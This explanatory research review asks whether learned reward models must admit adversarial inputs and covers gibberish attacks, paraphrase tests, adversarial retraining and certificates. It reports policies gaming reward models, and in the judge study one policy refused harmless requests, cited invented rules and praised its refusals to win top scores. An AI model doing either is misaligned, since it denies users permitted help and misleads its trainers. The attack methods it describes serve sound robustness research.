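# Whether every learned reward or value model must have adversarial inputs

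## What the claim says and how it could be true or false

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score for how good an output is, such as a chatbot's answer to a question. Developers train the network on human or other judgements, then train a second system to score highly. A value model predicts how well things will go from a given situation, such as the chance of winning from a position on a Go board. The system that learns from the score or is guided by it is called a policy. Formally, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the actions are the possible answers. The score is a proxy, or stand-in, for a true value that nobody can write down as a formula.

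A recurring worry in AI safety is that every learned reward or value model must have adversarial inputs, meaning bad outputs that score highly and that a search can find. If so, training a policy hard enough against any learned score will end in bad outputs. The worry covers at least three claims of very different strength, including one that is nearly trivial and one that is false if taken literally.

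### From comparisons to scores

The usual raw material is a pile of comparisons. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe, people see a prompt $x$ with two answers and mark the one they prefer. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, then links scores to choices. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$, the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

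$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 2 points gives 88%, and a lead of 4 gives 98%. Training adjusts the network to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. The network is typically a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into one number.

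The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. A score of 7 therefore means nothing by itself, and "scores highly" has to mean "scores higher than the other answers to this prompt". The loss also includes only the answers that someone compared, so the scores of all other answers depend on how the network extrapolates.

Value models have a similar gap. Lambert describes training them by regression towards the reward that the current policy goes on to collect, so they get no target for situations the policy never visits.

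### What the policy does with the score

Training the policy means raising its expected score, usually minus a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, multiplied by a weight $\beta$. The best policy under this objective has a closed form, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) states as

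$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. Each answer keeps its original probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its score. This is the sense in which a policy "searches" for high scores. The training procedure samples answers, scores them, and makes the high scorers more likely next time. No step in it asks why an answer scored well, and the policy needs no knowledge of the reward model's flaws to end up exploiting them.

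### Three claims and four answers

The three claims are these:

- The error claim: every learned model scores some input wrongly.
- The top-score claim: every learned model scores some bad input at least as high as the best good inputs.
- The nearness claim: almost every ordinary input has a wrongly scored input close to it.

Suppose a prompt has just four possible answers, with true values 10, 8, 2 and 0, and consider three scorers.

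| Answer | True value | Scorer with a mild error | Scorer with the worst answer on top | Pessimistic scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| B | 8 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 11 | 0 |

The scores 7, 9, 3, 1 wrongly put B above A, so a policy that maximizes the score picks B, worth 8, instead of A, worth 10. The scores 7, 6, 3, 11 order A, B and C correctly but put the worthless answer D on top. Both scorers are examples of the error claim, but only the second is an example of the top-score claim.

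Suppose also that the starting model gives the four answers probabilities of 50%, 40%, 9.9% and 0.1%, for an average true value of 8.4. Under the mild error with $\beta = 0.5$, the formula above moves about 98% of the probability to B, and the average falls to 8.0. Under the other scorer, a little optimisation can look successful even though the score is badly wrong. At $\beta = 1$, the probability of D rises from 0.1% to about 8%, but the average true value still rises to 8.8 because the policy also shifts from B to A. At $\beta = 0.5$, the probability of D reaches 84% and the average falls to 1.5.

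An ordinary accuracy test would miss this too. If testers draw pairs of different answers from the starting model, the mild scorer misorders 69% of them, since most pairs are A against B. The dangerous scorer misorders 0.3%, since D hardly ever appears. Average accuracy on typical outputs does not measure safety under optimisation, and in this example the more accurate scorer is the less safe one.

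Something like the dangerous case occurs with real networks. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) trained policies on process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning. The policies reached near-perfect scores while their accuracy on the problems stagnated, and a measurable part of the score gain came from stylistic shortcuts.

### Why the error claim is nearly trivial

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (word pieces), there are about $10^{470}$ possible answers of 100 tokens. A million comparisons include at most two million of them. Any answer outside those comparisons could be excellent or terrible without changing the training data. The same training run would give it the same score in both cases, so the score would be wrong in at least one. This applies to every answer outside the comparisons, so a network that scored all answers correctly would seem extraordinarily lucky.

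This is not a proof, because the correct rule might have a simple form that the learner can exploit. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) study a toy problem in which the correct rule is "yes if and only if certain switches are all on". They point out that a handful of queries reveals any such rule completely, because turning off one switch at a time, with the rest left on, shows which ones flip the answer to "no". A learner that knew the rule had this form could therefore get all of the million or so settings of 20 switches right from 20 labelled examples. Nobody has a comparably short description of which answers people value, so the error claim is safe enough for reward models, but it doesn't specify where the errors are or how high they score.

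### Why the literal top-score claim is false

The last column of the table comes from a deliberately simple scorer. People first check the true values of some answers, in this case only A and C. The scorer gives those answers their true values and gives every other answer the lowest possible score.

This scorer makes many errors. It gives B, a good answer, the lowest score, and with real text it would do the same to nearly every good answer. But a bad answer gets the low score it deserves if someone checked it, and the lowest possible score if nobody did. No bad answer reaches the top, as long as the checks are right and include at least one good answer. Comparisons among the checked answers cannot rule this scorer out either, since it orders every such pair correctly. The top-score claim therefore does not follow from the error claim, because for this scorer the error claim is true and the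 top-score claim is false.

A reward model that is robust because it gives every unchecked answer the same lowest score loses almost all of its usefulness, since developers build reward models to score answers that nobody has checked. On a prompt with checked answers, the policy learns to recite the best one, which a lookup table does with less computation. On a new prompt, every answer has the same score, so the factor $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is the same for all of them and cancels out. This leaves $\pi^* = \pi_{\text{ref}}$, which means training changes nothing. Bad answers do tie with good ones, but a tie gives the policy no reason to move towards the bad ones.

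The open question is about reward models that generalise, meaning they give high scores to at least some unchecked answers. For these models, something other than checking has to keep bad answers from scoring highly. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes the reward model as a proxy inferred from finitely many comparisons, and observes that regions the data never covered become important once a policy optimises against it. A theorem or an experiment would have to settle whether high-scoring bad answers must exist in those regions or only tend to.

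### Why image research asks for nearness

Much of the mathematics on adversarial inputs comes from image classification, where the attacker usually starts with a given picture, say of a stop sign, and tries to make the classifier get it wrong without changing the correct label. A norm-bounded perturbation is a change whose size, under a fixed distance such as the Euclidean distance, stays below a limit. If the limit is so small that people see no difference, the correct label stays the same, so any new answer from the classifier is a mistake and nobody needs to check it by hand.

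A policy in training does not start from a given picture. It can produce any answer to which the starting model assigns some probability, including one that resembles nothing in the data, and only the score counts. A single high-scoring bad answer is enough for the policy to go wrong, provided that the search finds it. Lambert notes that this kind of training samples outputs to which the model already gives non-negligible probability. The formula for $\pi^*$ includes a bad answer with a probability of $10^{-30}$, but no training run will draw it by chance. Training may still reach it through a series of less extreme answers with rising scores.

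Neither the nearness claim nor the top-score claim implies the other. The pessimistic scorer has errors everywhere, since it gives the lowest score to almost every rewording of a good checked answer, but it never gives a bad answer the top score. Conversely, a model could be right about every ordinary answer and all its neighbours but give its highest score to one remote string of nonsense. Proving that images always have misclassified neighbours, or that they don't, would therefore not settle the question about reward models.

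There is also a choice to make about what counts as an adversarial example. Diochnos and colleagues found three definitions in use. Write $h$ for the classifier's answer, $c$ for the truth, $x$ for the original input and $x'$ for the nearby altered one. Then $x'$ is an adversarial example

- by changed prediction, if $h(x') \neq h(x)$;
- by error region, if $h(x') \neq c(x')$;
- by corrupted instance, if $h(x') \neq c(x)$.

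The three definitions are equivalent when the classifier was right about $x$ and the alteration doesn't change the correct label. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, consider them nearly equivalent in practice for accurate classifiers and small perturbations. They differ when a small alteration changes the correct label. Suppose changing a few pixels really turns a 3 into an 8, and a perfect classifier labels the original 3 and the altered image 8. This is a successful attack under the changed-prediction and corrupted-instance definitions, but not under the error-region definition, which implies that a perfect classifier has no adversarial examples. The difference matters for text, because inserting the word "not" is a small edit that can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

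The error region definition suits reward models because what matters is the true value of the output the policy produces. Diochnos and colleagues recommend it as the default for classifiers as well. Their caution also applies to reward models: all three definitions concern whether a bad input exists, and finding one may be computationally infeasible.

### The argument that systems are exploitable by default

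In March 2023, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research, published *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. Its authors' best guess was that a moderately resourced adversary could exploit every machine learning system then solving a non-trivial task. They knew of none that had withstood a well-resourced attack. Their examples included language models, robot controllers and a superhuman Go program that lost to an opponent trained to beat it. They also cited a leading 2022 defence for image models, whose guaranteed accuracy fell to 54.6% under perturbations too small to see, below the 62% that AlexNet, an early deep network, managed on unaltered photographs in 2012.

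The article then applies this to training. Most plans for making an AI system safe use helper systems, such as reward models, to train or check the main one. When a helper supplies the training signal, training partly rewards the main system for exploiting it, and the adversary can be as simple as gradient descent. The article therefore rates the risk as high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward. It rates the risk as low to medium for imitation learning, where a model only copies demonstrations, but imitation limits performance to around human level, which is a milder version of the trade-off in using a pessimistic scorer.

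Subjective estimates from early 2023 gave a 20% probability that adversarial robustness would be solved before transformative AI (AI that reshapes the economy and society), 45% that it would be solved afterwards, and 35% that it would never be solved. "Solved" meant only that attackers would be unable in practice to cause catastrophes. They might still, for example, trick a system into giving them 10% more in a trade.

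The argument is limited as evidence for "must", and the article concedes some of the limits. The argument generalizes from systems that people attacked successfully, and the article acknowledges that most of the research behind it used settings unlike the ones that matter for alignment. It also grants that a system can be perfect at a narrow task, since an unbeatable tic-tac-toe player exists, and that people broke ciphers for decades before some held up. Critics reply that a reward model only needs to be reliable on what the current policy produces. Although the article is pessimistic, it gives a 65% probability to an eventual solution, so it does not hold that dangerous exploitability is inevitable. Its standard for a solution allows bounded errors, so robustness could count as "solved" even if every reward model still gave some bad answer a top score.

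## A top-ranked reward model that scores gibberish above good answers

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model with 8 billion parameters. The model ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of how well reward models pick out the better answer. The researchers found text that any reader would recognise as gibberish but that the model scores far above good answers.

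### The search and the scores

Zhang and colleagues ran the search using reinforcement learning on the reward model's score alone, with no requirement that the text be readable. They tested two versions, search 1 and search 2, on 100 prompts that included factual questions, requests for stories and matters of opinion. Each version produced eight responses per prompt, or 800 in total. For comparison, they scored one answer by OpenAI's GPT-5 to each prompt, as well as sequences of random tokens. A response counts as a success if it scores above GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. They then repeated the experiment on Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a sibling reward model that is built on a different language model and has a different scoring scale.

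| Text | Llama-based model: mean score | Llama-based model: success rate | Qwen-based model: mean score | Qwen-based model: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1% |
| Search 1 | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Search 2 | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

A few outliers don't explain these averages. On the Llama-based model, the lowest-scoring of each prompt's eight search 2 responses averaged +42.78. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the average lead in search 1 would mean about a 1 in 10 million chance that a judge prefers GPT-5's answer to the gibberish. The leads on the Qwen-based model are smaller, and on 6 of the 100 prompts none of the eight search 2 responses outscored GPT-5's answer.

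### What the random tokens and the length test show

The Llama-based reward model usually gives strange text low scores, a bit like the pessimistic scorer. It scored the random tokens, which are about as strange as text can be, 21 points below the GPT-5 answers on average. The responses in search 2 scored even lower before training began, with a mean of −18.15 and a success rate of about 1%. The high-scoring gibberish is therefore an exception that the search had to find, not a sign that the model gives high or erratic scores to anything unfamiliar. A developer who checked the model on random strings would have concluded that it handles nonsense well.

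The high score also doesn't come from short fragments that score well wherever they appear. Zhang and colleagues cut the search 1 responses at various lengths and had the Llama-based model score the pieces. The shortest pieces had negative average scores. At seven-eighths of full length the average was still only about +7, well below GPT-5's, and adding the last eighth took it above +30. The study gives no mechanism for this jump. It would be a mistake to infer that a length limit is a defence, because the search had optimised these responses at full length, and a search under a tighter limit might find different text. (Why networks have such regions at all is a further question, to which superposition, the storage of more features than a network has dimensions, is one proposed answer.)

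### How far the result goes

For these two models, this result demonstrates the top-score claim about as directly as an experiment can. Most studies of over-optimised reward models need a second, better model to judge which outputs are bad, and that model can also be wrong. Readers can recognise gibberish as a bad answer without a second model.

The top-score claim compares bad inputs with the best good ones, but the experiment compares them with only one GPT-5 answer per prompt, and nobody searched for the highest-scoring good answer. Some of the GPT-5 answers scored much higher than average, including a story that reached +30.63 on the Llama-based model. The problem seems minor there, since search 2 averaged +43.78. It is more serious for the Qwen-based model, where one GPT-5 answer scored +18.50, above the average of either search.

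The result does not show that every reward model has such inputs, because both targets belong to one product family, have 8 billion parameters and output a single number. It also does not show that ordinary training would produce gibberish, because Zhang and colleagues used no penalty for drifting from the starting model.

The factor $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ in the formula for the best policy gives a rough idea of how much a penalty of weight $\beta$ matters. Suppose all ordinary answers score the same and one gibberish text scores $L$ points more. The gibberish gets more than half of the probability once the starting model gives it a probability above roughly $e^{-L/\beta}$. Take $L = 26.3$, the average lead in search 2, and a text of 2,000 tokens:

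- At $\beta = 0.1$ the threshold is about $10^{-114}$. The starting model would have to give each token a probability of 88% on (geometric) average, so the penalty would keep out most gibberish.
- At $\beta = 0.01$ an average of 27% per token is enough. The gibberish in the study was repetitive, and language models predict repetition easily, so this is not obviously out of reach.
- At $\beta = 0.001$ the text could be as improbable as random tokens and still win.

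These figures describe the best policy, which training may never find. No one has tested whether a path of intermediate texts with rising scores leads to the gibberish under a realistic penalty. Work on milder errors also suggests that the amount of drift matters. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the preferences of a 70-billion-parameter model. They describe how performance, as judged by the larger model, can level off or fall when the drift allowed exceeds a certain amount.

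Drift penalties are better at keeping out gibberish than readable answers that exploit the reward model. A bad answer in fluent prose may be quite probable under the starting model, so the penalty does little to exclude it.

### Rewrites that preserve the meaning

The gibberish is far from an ordinary answer, so it is not evidence for the nearness claim. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a test of that claim for text. It applies 28 kinds of rewrite to items from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. Each item is a prompt with a better and a worse answer, and the rewrites should leave the ranking unchanged. Some use fixed templates, such as adding quotation marks. Others imitate everyday noise, such as typos and paraphrases, and the rest target code, mathematics or safety.

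Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model prefers the better answer, and guessing gives 50%. Wu and colleagues tested ten leading models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Seven of them assign scores, and the other three are generative, meaning a language model reads both answers and names the better one. The table shows accuracy before and after six of the rewrites for three Skywork models, including an 8-billion-parameter predecessor of the models in the gibberish study.

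| Rewrite | 8B, scores | 27B, scores | 70B, generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks around everything | 91% → 92% | 79% → 77% | 95% → 95% |
| Typos from neighbouring keys | 91% → 87% | 83% → 66% | 92% → 90% |
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 83% → 68% | 92% → 82% |
| Characters swapped for lookalikes | 90% → 59% | 83% → 63% | 92% → 59% |
| Answer formats swapped (mathematics) | 95% → 73% | 91% → 71% | 97% → 83% |
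| Comments calling right code bad and wrong code good | 93% → 22% | 80% → 39% | 99% → 42% |

In the original mathematics items, the better answer always gave its result in one format and the worse answer in another. Swapping the two formats lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 22 points, so it had been relying partly on the format. The rewrites also changed the benchmark's ranking. After 18 of the 28, the score-giving model with the highest original accuracy was no longer the best of the seven.

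This is suggestive but incomplete evidence for nearness. Paraphrasing lowers accuracy by 10 to 16 points in the table, so many ordinary comparisons have a close neighbour that the model gets wrong, but the nearness claim is that *almost every* input has one. However, Wu and colleagues designed the rewrites by hand, without adapting them to any model, and they expect targeted ones to do more damage. A search over all paraphrases of each item might come closer to supporting the full claim, but they didn't run one.

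"Close" also refers to meaning here, unlike for images, so the characters of the rewritten text may have changed completely. Some of the noisier rewrites don't preserve the meaning perfectly. And because the benchmark doesn't require the bad answer to score highly, a ranking can reverse just because the good answer lost points, which is the harmless kind of error that a pessimistic scorer makes.

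A reward model can also make the opposite error and give the same score when the meaning changes. *Reward Under Attack* found that process reward models detected corrupted logic inconsistently, even though they seemed robust to changes of style, which moved their scores by less than 0.1. For a model that scores reasoning, the adversarial input to worry about may be a good answer with one step of its argument broken.

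Training can reduce this kind of sensitivity. Wu and colleagues penalised a reward model for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently. On ordinary conversations, the average accuracy loss across rewrites fell from 15.3 to 7.9 points, but accuracy on the unaltered items fell from 93.6% to 90.5%.

### Larger, generative and reasoning models

A limited literature search in October 2026 found no repeat of the gibberish attack on a larger or generative reward model. The evidence on whether such models resist adversarial search is therefore indirect and comes from weaker attacks or ordinary training.

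Larger reward models are not reliably harder to exploit. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight score-giving models of 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on pairs of answers, one good and one altered to exploit reward models. On average, the models scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of cases, but several did worse than chance on particular alterations. The 20-billion-parameter model did worse than some models of 3 and 8 billion parameters in most categories.

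Generative models can fail on much simpler inputs than optimised gibberish. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave language models a question, the correct answer and a response, and asked whether the response was right. The responses had no content. Some, for example, were a single punctuation mark, and others introduced a solution without giving one. Averaged over ten such responses and five sets of questions, Llama 3 70B accepted 81% of them, GPT-4o 15% and OpenAI's o1 6%. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters accepted fewer than those with 32 and 72 billion. Asking for step-by-step reasoning and taking a majority vote lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's error rate from 67% to 51% but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's from 13% to 40%. Retraining brought the rate close to zero on the tested inputs.

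Zhao and colleagues found the problem by accident, when a policy in training collapsed into producing only these opening phrases. So a training run reached empty text even though nobody had designed it as an attack. This fits the arithmetic above, because a starting model is far more likely to produce a stock phrase of a few words than a long string of gibberish.

Tests of judges as training signals have had mixed results. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used the 120-billion-parameter model gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to imitate its marks from 0 to 9. They then trained policies against the smaller judges. When the judges gave a mark without reasoning first, most policies ended up with the full 9 points from these judges while their marks from gpt-oss-120b fell. This happened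 at every judge size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, though it took longer with larger judges. A drift penalty, tried at four weights with the largest judge, didn't prevent it.

Judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters that reason before scoring seemed to solve the problem, because policies trained against them also got high scores from gpt-oss-120b. Liu and colleagues then inspected 100 outputs from one such policy. In every one, the policy refused a harmless request, cited an invented rule that forbade it, and added a note praising its own refusal. gpt-oss-120b gave 9 out of 9 to a refusal to write a short essay on good habits. No answer can score higher, so this is an example of the top-score claim without the gap in the gibberish study, and the text is readable. The instructions to gpt-oss-120b already included rules against manipulation, and further rewording didn't help. The trick also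 worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred this policy's output to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time in a creative writing test.

The small reasoning judges may have picked up the weakness from gpt-oss-120b, because Liu and colleagues had trained them on its written reasoning. When they left that step out, policies still got top marks from the small judges but no longer got high marks from gpt-oss-120b. If the judges did copy the weakness, that would explain why a search against a 4-billion-parameter judge also found an exploit for a model 30 times its size.

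Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) report a different ranking in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained generative judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters for creative writing, using a 32-billion-parameter model as the standard. Reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories, but judges that answered directly produced better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the policy's chess-style rating under the standard peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by the end of the run. Their reasoning judges had no reasoning from the standard to imitate, which may explain why they behaved more like the judges Liu and colleagues trained without such imitation.

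Raychev and colleagues found that larger judges helped, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) summarises similar older results for score-giving models, where policies trained against larger reward models scored higher on the reference model. But the creative writing experiments also used a learned model as the standard, and it agreed with readers' votes on 79% of held-out story pairs. A higher rating from it could mean better stories or, as with gpt-oss-120b, a more effective exploit.

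## Reward models retrained on their own adversarial inputs

When a reward model gives a bad answer a high score, developers can label the answer as bad and retrain the model on it. Several groups have tried this method, called adversarial training, on reward models since 2025. It makes known flaws harder to exploit, but it did not remove them in the study that searched hardest for them after retraining.

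### Adv-RM: a policy trained to attack the reward model

An attacker can produce thousands of high-scoring answers, but someone then has to decide which are bad. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, Adv-RM, that uses a second reward model to identify the bad ones. If the model under attack scores an answer highly and the second model scores it very low, the answer is probably unlike anything in the training data, and probably bad.

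1. Train an attacker policy by reinforcement learning, starting from an ordinary chatbot with 8 billion parameters. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ it receives

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $R_1$ is the target's score, $R_2$ is the second model's score, and $T(x)$ is the average score that the target gives the original chatbot's answers. The constant $C$ makes the second case always pay less than the first.

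2. Keep the answers that beat $T(x)$ and on which the two models disagree far more than they do on ordinary answers.
3. Pair each one with an ordinary answer of above-average score, and mark the ordinary answer as the better of the two.
4. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons, train a new reward model from scratch, and return to step 1.

The weight $\lambda$ is larger than 1. With equal weights, the attacker can meet its objective with answers that both models score highly, but to different degrees. In a simulated test, equal weights reduced the attacker's success rate from 93% to 16%.

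In the simulated test, a 70-billion-parameter reward model served as the standard of quality, and the attack targeted 8-billion-parameter models trained on its preferences. Bukharin and colleagues also used the test to check whether disagreement is a good indicator of low quality. It wasn't on ordinary answers, where the correlation between disagreement and quality was only −0.05, but the correlation was −0.70 on the attacker's answers.

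They then attacked three leading reward models. An attack counted as a success if the model preferred the attacker's answer to one that the judge considered better.

| Target | Success, human judges | Success, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Success, Llama 405B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4, 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% |

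The 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model to answers without punctuation. So a deliberate search works on reward models about forty times larger than the one in the gibberish study. The test was easier, though, because the attacker didn't have to beat an answer by GPT-5. The human figures are also based on about 50 examples per method.

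### What retraining achieved

Bukharin and colleagues retrained 8-billion-parameter reward models of their own, rather than those three models. In the simulated test, the attack had worked nearly every time on such models. It became less successful with each round of retraining and no longer worked after two.

They also trained new policies on the retrained reward models. With real preference data, these policies stayed better than the starting chatbot for two to three times as many training steps as policies trained in the usual way. In the simulated test, peak performance rose only a little, so the benefit was mostly a later and milder decline. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. Two rounds tripled the compute, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours. Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the policies worse, perhaps because the attacker's answers resemble one another.

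Bukharin and colleagues report only the success of their own attack after retraining, so they don't directly show whether the robustness carried over to other attacks. The longer policy training is indirect evidence that it did to some extent, because an ordinary policy searches for high scores without being trained to make two reward models disagree.

The failed attack after round two is limited evidence that the reward model is robust. The attacker is rewarded for finding answers on which the two reward models disagree, so its training does little to steer it toward bad answers that both score highly. Bukharin and colleagues list this as a limitation.

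### REFORM: a search guided by the reward model itself

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, do without a second reward model. Their method, REFORM, first trains a policy on preferences with the labels flipped, so that its answers are reliably bad. At each step of an answer, REFORM considers this policy's most probable next tokens and picks the one with the best combination of reward score and fluency, which produces a bad answer chosen to score well. REFORM also does the reverse, using a well-behaved policy to search for good answers that score badly.

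Pathmanathan and Huang generated variants of the 5% of training pairs that the reward model fitted best. They kept the variants that reversed the model's ranking, added them to the training data with the correct labels, and retrained the model. One dataset grew from 42,537 pairs to 46,790.

Pathmanathan and Huang tested robustness with four changes that the search had not targeted: padding an answer with extra words, capitalising harmful words, repeating harmful phrases and misspelling harmful words. They measured how far each change reduced the share of pairs ranked correctly by reward models built from Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, and reported an average improvement of 35% to 45% with REFORM. Capitalisation was an exception, with slightly worse results. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other, but with 512 test pairs these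 drops could be noise.

This is better evidence of carry-over than Adv-RM's results. But the four changes follow fixed recipes that nobody adapted to the retrained model. Pathmanathan and Huang say they don't claim universal robustness, for instance to paraphrases in different styles.

### A harder test with several attacks

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, trained 3-billion-parameter reward models against some attacks, then tested them against those attacks and others. The other two studies did not run this test. They took 100 prompts, each with one good and three bad answers that the models had ranked correctly, and tried to edit the bad answers so that one outscored the good answer. The search tried up to 256 candidates per step for up to 512 steps, or up to about 131,000 candidates per answer.

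It used three kinds of edit. Simple edits insert, delete or swap characters and words. Gradient-guided swaps use the reward model's own parameters to choose replacement tokens. Plausible-word swaps use a separate language model to generate replacement words that fit the context. In a further test, Tamber and colleagues inserted an unrelated sentence into the good answer and counted a success whenever the answer's score went up. The table gives the success rate of each attack.

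| Trained against | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible-word swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% |
| Combination | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

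The combination leaves out paraphrases and adds training on small shifts in the numerical representation of each token. It does best or ties for best against every attack except plausible-word swaps, the one attack that no training method used. Those swaps succeed about as often as before, but they take an average of 83 steps instead of 49. There was some transfer between the other attacks, since training on gradient-guided swaps cut the success rate of simple edits by about 20 points.

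Penalising score differences between paraphrases helped against the fixed rewrites in reWordBench, as the previous section described, but the paraphrase row shows that it does almost nothing against a search for adversarial inputs.

The test counts a bad answer as still bad after it has been edited, but dozens of plausible word swaps could occasionally correct a wrong answer, or at least turn it into a different one. This seems unlikely to fully explain success rates of 97%, but it could explain part of them.

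The retrained reward models were still useful. Tamber and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter policies against them and had Gemini 3 Flash compare these policies with ones trained on an ordinary reward model. The new policies won 46% of comparisons and lost 43% at the weaker drift penalty, and won 46% and lost 40% at the stronger one, with the rest tied. The new policies also drifted less from the starting model. The improvement is small but statistically significant, with the reservation that the judge is another learned model.

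### Why surviving an attack is not a proof

After retraining, the attack in Adv-RM no longer worked, while those used by Tamber and colleagues still mostly succeeded. The results are compatible because an attack's success rate depends on both the attack and the model. Tamber and colleagues found that the same models appeared more robust than they were when the search for adversarial inputs had a smaller budget.

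If an attack fails on all 128 test prompts, then with 95% confidence it succeeds on fewer than about 2.3% of similar prompts. This bound doesn't apply to a different attack, or to the same attack with ten times the budget. The top-score claim is about all possible answers, and a search of 131,000 candidates covers almost none of them.

Retraining also produces a new function with its own errors. The added pairs correct the scores of some bad answers and perhaps of similar ones, but they can also raise or lower scores elsewhere. The record in related fields is discouraging. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) write in *CERT-ED* that later attacks routinely break defences for text classifiers, and that adversarial training protects less well against attacks it did not include. Later attacks have also broken defences for image classifiers and Go programs.

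### What a certificate would have to cover

The alternative to testing is a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that no change of a specified kind will alter a model's answer. Early certificates for text cover only a few kinds of change. *SAFER* (2020) guarantees that a classifier's answer stays correct whichever words an attacker replaces with synonyms from a fixed table. Huang and colleagues point out that inserting a single word voids such a guarantee.

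Later work allows a wider range of edits. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (2020) proves, for certain texts and networks, that replacing any one word with any other does not change the network's answer. Huang and colleagues cover insertions, deletions and substitutions of arbitrary words, up to a set number of edits.

Their method shows why that maximum is small. It deletes each word of the text at random with a high probability $p$, classifies what remains, repeats this thousands of times and takes a vote. If an attacker has substituted $r$ words, all of them disappear with probability $p^r$, and in those cases the classifier sees exactly what it would have seen without the attack. The attacker can therefore change at most a share $1 - p^r$ of the votes. If the top class has a share $\mu_1$ of the votes and the runner-up $\mu_2$, the guaranteed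 number of edits is

$$r = \left\lfloor \log_{p} \frac{2 + \mu_2 - \mu_1}{2} \right\rfloor.$$

With $p = 0.9$ and a unanimous vote, this gives a guarantee of 6 edits, because 7 could in principle change more than half of the votes. The median guarantee ranged from 2 edits on film reviews averaging 231 words to 8 on news articles averaging 385 words. A guarantee of 8 edits covers about $10^{55}$ texts, a tiny fraction of what a policy could write.

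These certificates guarantee that a model gives the same output for every text close to a given one, so they address only the nearness claim. Covering more edits would not make them sufficient for reward models. Ruling out the top-score claim would require a guarantee that no bad answer, however far from the data, scores as high as the best good ones.

It would also need a formal definition of "bad". Existing certificates don't need one, because they guarantee that the answer stays the same whether or not it should. This can backfire when an edit changes the meaning of the text. If two edits can never change the verdict on a film review, then inserting a "not" that reverses the review's meaning can't change it either, and the verdict is now wrong. The method of Huang and colleagues lost the most accuracy on film reviews, about 5 points, and they suggest this sensitivity to single words as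 a reason.

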